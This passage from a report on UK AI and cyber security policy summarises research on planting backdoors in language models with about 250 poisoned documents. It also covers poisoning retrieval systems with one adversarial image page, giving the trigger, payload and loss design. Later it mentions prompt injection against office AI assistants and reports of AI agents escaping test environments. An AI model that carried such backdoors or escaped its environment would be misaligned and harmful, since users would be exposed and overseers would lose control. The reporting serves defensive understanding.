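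In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues examined how much training data an attacker would have to corrupt to plant a backdoor in a language model. They work at the AI Security Institute, the Turing, Anthropic, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They thank "His Majesty's Government" for its support but do not name LASR.

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger phrase and act normally otherwise, so ordinary tests can miss it. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the public web, where an attacker can publish pages for them to collect. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models safer than small ones, because they train on more data and the same share of it would be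 more text than anyone could plausibly plant.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and the larger ones were trained on more text, as they would be in practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

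The attack succeeded on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. This was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens. If the attacker had needed the same share in both cases, poisoning the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

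The pattern held in other experiments. The researchers trained an existing model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They also poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, so that a model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. In that case, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

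This is a strong result about how models learn, but it does not show that anyone could sabotage a commercial product with 250 web pages. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that follows, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Leading commercial models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, so developers cannot be sure that the number of pages needed stays constant at that scale. Even so, developers should not rely on the size of their training data to dilute an attack.

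The other paper, *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), deals with systems that look up documents before they answer a question. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, mostly from the Turing, studied a version that stores each page as an image, which preserves charts and tables. One model, the retriever, picks the page that best matches the question, and a second model reads the page and writes the answer.

The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could corrupt such a system by adding a single page. The page had to do two things: persuade the retriever to select it and make the second model give the attacker's answer. They started with an ordinary page and changed its pixels slightly over 250 steps, guided by a combined score:

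L = 2R + G

R measures how far the page is from being selected for the right questions, and G measures how far the answer is from the one the attacker wants. Lower values are better for the attacker. The researchers weighted retrieval twice as heavily as the answer.

They ran the main tests on a collection of 1,000 pages and 100 questions. When the attacker knew both models and targeted one question, an older retriever called CLIP always ranked the poisoned page first. Two newer retrievers ranked it first in 40 to 80 per cent of runs and nearly always in their top five. The researchers then tried to make one page corrupt the answer to every question. CLIP ranked that page first at least 90 per cent of the time, but the newer retrievers never did.

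Attackers who did not know the models did much worse. Pages designed to fool one pair of models were never selected when both models in the target system were different. Asking a commercial AI system to draw a misleading page worked better, at least against a single question, probably because the page contained readable text. The percentages for single questions are rough because the researchers repeated each attack only five times.

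Shereen and colleagues also tried several defences. A second AI model used as a judge could detect many of the bad answers, but an attacker who knew which judge was in use could design a page to fool it. Replacing an old retriever therefore looks like a better first step than adding a judge, although the newer retrievers were still vulnerable to targeted attacks from someone who knew the system. CLIP, the older and weaker retriever, remains popular, with 7.2 million downloads in a month.

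### How LASR differs from the AI Security Institute

LASR's remit overlaps with that of the AI Security Institute. People from the institute and the Turing worked together on the poisoning study, and LASR's sponsorship call listed the institute as a partner. However, LASR's public programmes focus on making AI systems harder to attack, while the institute mainly tests what the most advanced models can do and tells governments and developers about the dangers.

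The AI Security Institute also covers a wider range of risks than LASR. Its *Our Research Agenda* includes AI assistance with chemical and biological weapons, crime, manipulation of people, and AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight. None of these appears among LASR's public research areas.

The AI Security Institute consults LASR and the NCSC to identify how AI-driven cyber attacks could cause serious harm. It then works out what a model would need to be able to do in each case and builds tests for those abilities. It had more than 80 automated tests when it published the agenda. This consultation is the clearest public sign that LASR also contributes to work on the threat McFadden described at Lancaster House.

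The institute is much larger than LASR, as far as outsiders can tell. It has more than a hundred technical experts, whereas LASR's known staff are nine researchers at the Turing and ten students at Oxford, with an unknown number of others at other universities and inside the agencies. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a single grant scheme at the institute worth £5 million, about three-fifths of LASR's original budget.

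Ministers have also given the institute a more prominent role abroad. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the institute would take "a significant role" in developing a shared understanding of technical standards. He linked this to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, during which Burnham wanted to address AI. The institute keeps some of its methods secret too, but it can publish test results and negotiate openly with other governments, which would be difficult for a partnership whose work is mostly classified.

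## The cyber security bill and AI in the civil service

Most of the hospitals, water companies and IT suppliers that McFadden wanted better defended will never work with LASR. The government's main measure for them is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would widen the cyber security duties of essential services and their suppliers. Parliament had still not passed it on 5 December 2026. McFadden's other large project at the Cabinet Office was to make the civil service more productive, partly with AI, and that project also gives the government more to defend.

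### What the bill would require

The bill amends regulations from 2018, known as the NIS Regulations after the "network and information systems" they protect. These cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Organisations within their scope must take "appropriate and proportionate" steps to secure the systems their services depend on. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* describes four groups that the bill would add:

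| New group | What it does | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres above a certain size | Store and process other organisations' data | Ofcom |
| Medium and large managed service providers | Run IT helpdesks, security and similar services for clients | Information Commission |
| Large load controllers | Manage electricity demand from smart appliances such as car chargers | The energy department and Ofgem in Great Britain |
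| Designated critical suppliers | Provide something an essential service cannot easily do without | The regulator that designates them |

The last group is a response to cases like the June 2024 attack on a company that ran pathology services for the NHS. The attack led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

At present an organisation must report an incident to its regulator only if the incident has significantly disrupted its service. Hackers who have entered a hospital's systems but have not yet locked them may therefore go unreported. The bill would extend reporting to incidents that could have a significant impact. The organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, and inform the NCSC at the same time. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules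 raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that the first notice would give only basic facts. Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to warn any customers the incident had probably harmed.

The wider reporting duty would help the NCSC see how common "prepositioning" is, which is relevant to McFadden's warnings about hostile states. It would also raise the number of recorded incidents even if the number of attacks stayed the same. A 24-hour notice is unlikely to establish whether the attacker used AI.

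The bill would also raise maximum fines. As introduced, it set the limit for serious breaches at £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and for lesser ones at £10 million or 2 per cent. The existing maximum is a flat £17 million, a small sum for a multinational cloud company. Ministers would also gain the power to order regulators or regulated organisations to act against an imminent threat to national security.

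The government estimates that cyber attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion and that the legislation would cost less than £150 million a year. The bill would have to prevent about 1 per cent of those losses to pay for itself, but it covers only part of the economy, whereas the loss figure covers all of it. The bill excludes shops, so the retailers whose troubles McFadden called a wake-up call would have no new duties, although some of the IT companies that serve them would. It also excludes central government departments, so the new rules would not have applied to the Department for Work and Pensions, which hackers attacked in November 2026. The government relies on a separate £210 million action plan, published in January 2026, for its own systems.

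### Whether the bill covers AI

The bill contained nothing specific to AI when ministers introduced it. Its duties apply whatever tools an attacker uses, so a water company would have to report a serious AI-enabled intrusion like any other. It would also have to secure any AI system that its water supply depended on. Companies would not have duties under the bill just because they develop AI models. The law firm DLA Piper noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, included no dedicated AI bill.

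The government changed its approach in the autumn. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that ministers were considering how the bill, which McFadden had promoted, could deal better with both AI cyber risks and loss of control, for instance through near-miss reporting.

A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set out the detail later in secondary legislation (rules they make under an Act), after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, instead read the clause as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their products.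 Both accounts may be correct, since a clause that leaves the detail to later rules can permit much more than the present ministers intend.

MPs outside the government wanted more. A month after the amendment appeared, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, including the lack of a statutory power to examine AI models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous activity. Narayan's statement supports the first point, since the government had spent weeks working with the AI companies and the United States to keep the AI Security Institute's access to models before their release. A legal right of access would have made much of that work unnecessary, at least for companies within reach of British law.

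### McFadden's part in the bill

McFadden promoted the bill, but it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the UK government's *Cyber attacks are "wake up call" for businesses*, published days before the Manchester speech, he said the bill would make more than 1,000 private IT providers improve their security and would give new powers to the Technology Secretary, then Peter Kyle. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, as the sponsor.

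The government promised the bill in July 2024, but Kendall did not introduce it until 12 November 2025, two months after McFadden left the Cabinet Office. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, opened the first full debate on 6 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). The Commons had not finished with the bill when the parliamentary session ended, so MPs carried it over, and it returned on 14 May 2026, according to Westminster Brief.

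The Commons completed its work on the bill on 16 June. That day, according to the MP Valerie Vaz, the House voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on Britain's dependence on foreign technology. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reported that the bill reached the Lords the next day. Ministers did address a related concern through late amendments that would let them restrict risky technology suppliers, according to Townsend's *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

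MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The two Houses must agree on one text before the bill can become law, and most of it will not apply immediately after that. The power to amend the regime would take effect the day the bill becomes law, and the government's power to set priorities for regulators two months later. The reporting deadlines, the directions power and the duties on data centres and suppliers need secondary legislation first.

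Ministerial responsibility has since shifted. By September the technology department's web page carried a *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), named after the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and Narayan made his October statement from the Cabinet Office. McFadden's 2025 remark that several ministers shared the work of national security is still fair.

### The resilience plan and reliance on the market

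McFadden's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 covered emergencies of every kind, including floods, pandemics and cyber attacks. It set out how the government would assess the country's readiness, involve the public and strengthen public services, and it prepared for a national test of emergency alerts on mobile phones that September. It placed no new legal duties on companies because it was not a law.

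Joseph Jarnecki and Jamie MacColl thought the government's whole approach was too cautious. In RUSI's *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy*, they argued that Britain still relied largely on market forces to solve problems the market had helped to create. Too few organisations have a commercial reason or a legal duty to meet basic standards. Software makers have little reason to spend money on security because their contracts leave customers to bear the cost when a product fails.

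Jarnecki and MacColl acknowledged that the government had published rigorous codes of practice, including one on AI security, but pointed out that companies could ignore them. Carla Baker, a specialist who contributed to RUSI's *Perspectives on the Next UK National Cyber Strategy* (2025), called the codes and certificates a "patchwork" and noted that the ones for AI and software overlapped. The bill partly answers the first complaint, for the organisations it covers, but does much less about the second.

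In July 2026 the government launched another voluntary scheme, the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which asks companies to treat security as a board matter, use the NCSC's early warning service and promote basic certification among their suppliers. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) reported that 60 organisations had joined and that nobody would enforce the pledge. Attackers had hit M&S, the Co-op and Harrods in the same weeks of 2025, but of the three only M&S signed.

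Voluntary schemes are cheaper than regulation and quicker to start, and some may work. Jarnecki and MacColl reasonably proposed that ministers who prefer voluntary schemes should explain how they will measure the results and at what point they would turn to compulsion. Ministers could have explained this in the new national cyber strategy that McFadden promised for the end of 2025. In October 2026 Narayan was still referring to an "upcoming" National Cyber Action Plan.

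### McFadden's case for AI in the civil service

McFadden began his campaign for civil service reform on 9 December 2024 in east London, where he said the state should behave more like a start-up. He offered £100 million for small teams that would test changes to public services and adjust them based on the results. In March 2025 he set a target for one in ten civil servants to work in digital or technology roles within five years. In June 2025 the government announced that more than 400,000 civil servants would be offered practical AI training from that autumn, as part of his programme.

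Starmer made the strongest version of the argument in March 2025, when he said that no official should spend substantial time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. He also said that digital reform could save or free up £45 billion a year. That figure was a government review's projection of what full digitisation might achieve across the public sector, not a saving anyone had observed. It includes moving paper services online and replacing clumsy processes, so it is not an estimate of what AI would save.

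Unions were wary, particularly because the government also planned to cut departments' administrative budgets by 15 per cent by the end of the decade. Mike Clancy, the general secretary of Prospect, said civil servants were not opposed to reform but that ministers should carry it out with staff and their unions. He warned against copying the rhetoric and tactics of the Trump administration's cuts. Downing Street replied that it was not taking a chainsaw to the system. But ministers wanted the time saved by AI tools to lead to both a better service and fewer staff.

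### What the Copilot trials measured

The government's largest published trial gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, in the last three months of 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a normal working day. The Government Digital Service, which ran the trial, relied on users' own reports and did not measure the quantity or quality of their work.

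Self-reported time savings are weak evidence. People have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and those who enjoy using it may guess too high. People may also count the minutes saved on a first draft but forget the time they spent correcting it. Even an accurate report shows only that one person finished one task sooner. The department as a whole may have gained nothing if colleagues then have more and longer documents to read.

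The Department for Business and Trade studied Copilot more closely, distributing 1,000 licences over the same period, mostly to volunteers. About 300 of the users agreed to let researchers analyse their data. The researchers asked staff to keep diaries, watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot, and assessed the results.

Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but were only slightly quicker at writing emails. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, although staff had recorded time savings for data analysis in their diaries. The evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Few people took part in the observed tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the mismatch between the diaries and the Excel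 results is a good reason to distrust the 26-minute figure.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which McFadden was by then running, published its own evaluation in early 2026. The researchers compared Copilot users with staff who had no licence, and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. The comparison group is an improvement on the first trial, but the estimate still came from surveys. The three trials together make it likely that Copilot helps with some writing and searching, but they do not support a saving anywhere near £45 billion.

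Another use of AI has produced results that are easier to count. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government software code from 18 departments, or about two and a half per collection. He did not say how serious the flaws were or how many an ordinary scan would have caught, but repaired flaws are a more concrete result than self-reported time savings. The government has extended the programme.

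### Old computers and new AI

McFadden's two aims conflict most sharply in the government's older computer systems. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that independent checks on 58 critical government systems had found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also using at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems, which are hard to maintain or protect, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were. One in three of the government's cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

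Two months later the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, warned that old technology and poor data could also hold back AI in government. It said 21 of the 72 highest-risk legacy systems still had no funding for repairs. Replacing them would therefore help both of McFadden's projects, while spending the money on AI licences would help at most one.

In Manchester, McFadden would not promise that government systems were "bombproof", and AI assistants could weaken them further. An AI assistant is most useful when it can search an office's emails, files and records, but that access also makes it useful to an attacker, who could exploit it with a prompt injection. If the assistant can also act on what it finds, a successful attack could do more than leak information. Connecting the assistant to an old database gives attackers a new way into a system that its owners may already struggle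 to update.

McFadden told MPs in June 2025 that attackers had recently hit the Legal Aid Agency, a government body. In the same answer, recorded by Westminster Brief, he said that moving public sector cyber security to the technology department would integrate it better with the Government Digital Service. The move put the people responsible for security alongside those promoting Copilot. Security staff can now raise problems before a tool is widely used, but they may find it harder to object to a programme their own department is promoting.

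The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems. Narayan said officials were developing plans for incidents in which agents cause serious harm. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI-driven attacks on longstanding weaknesses, and called for urgent investment.

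### AI and jobs

As Work and Pensions Secretary, McFadden now deals with AI mainly as a possible cause of unemployment, but he has said little about it on record. He has spoken mainly about young people. In his September 2026 party conference speech, *Pat McFadden sets out plans to put work and opportunity at heart*, he called it shameful that almost a million of them were not in work, education or training. He pointed to a £2.5 billion Youth Guarantee and £3,000 payments to businesses that give a young person a first job.

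In *Employment* (2026), a written parliamentary exchange, the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked what discussions McFadden had held with cabinet colleagues about AI's effect on entry-level jobs. Andrew Western, another minister in McFadden's department, replied with its position on 16 November. He said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" and that the government was watching for future changes. He listed training schemes, apprenticeships and £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute, but did not say whether McFadden had discussed the matter with anyone.
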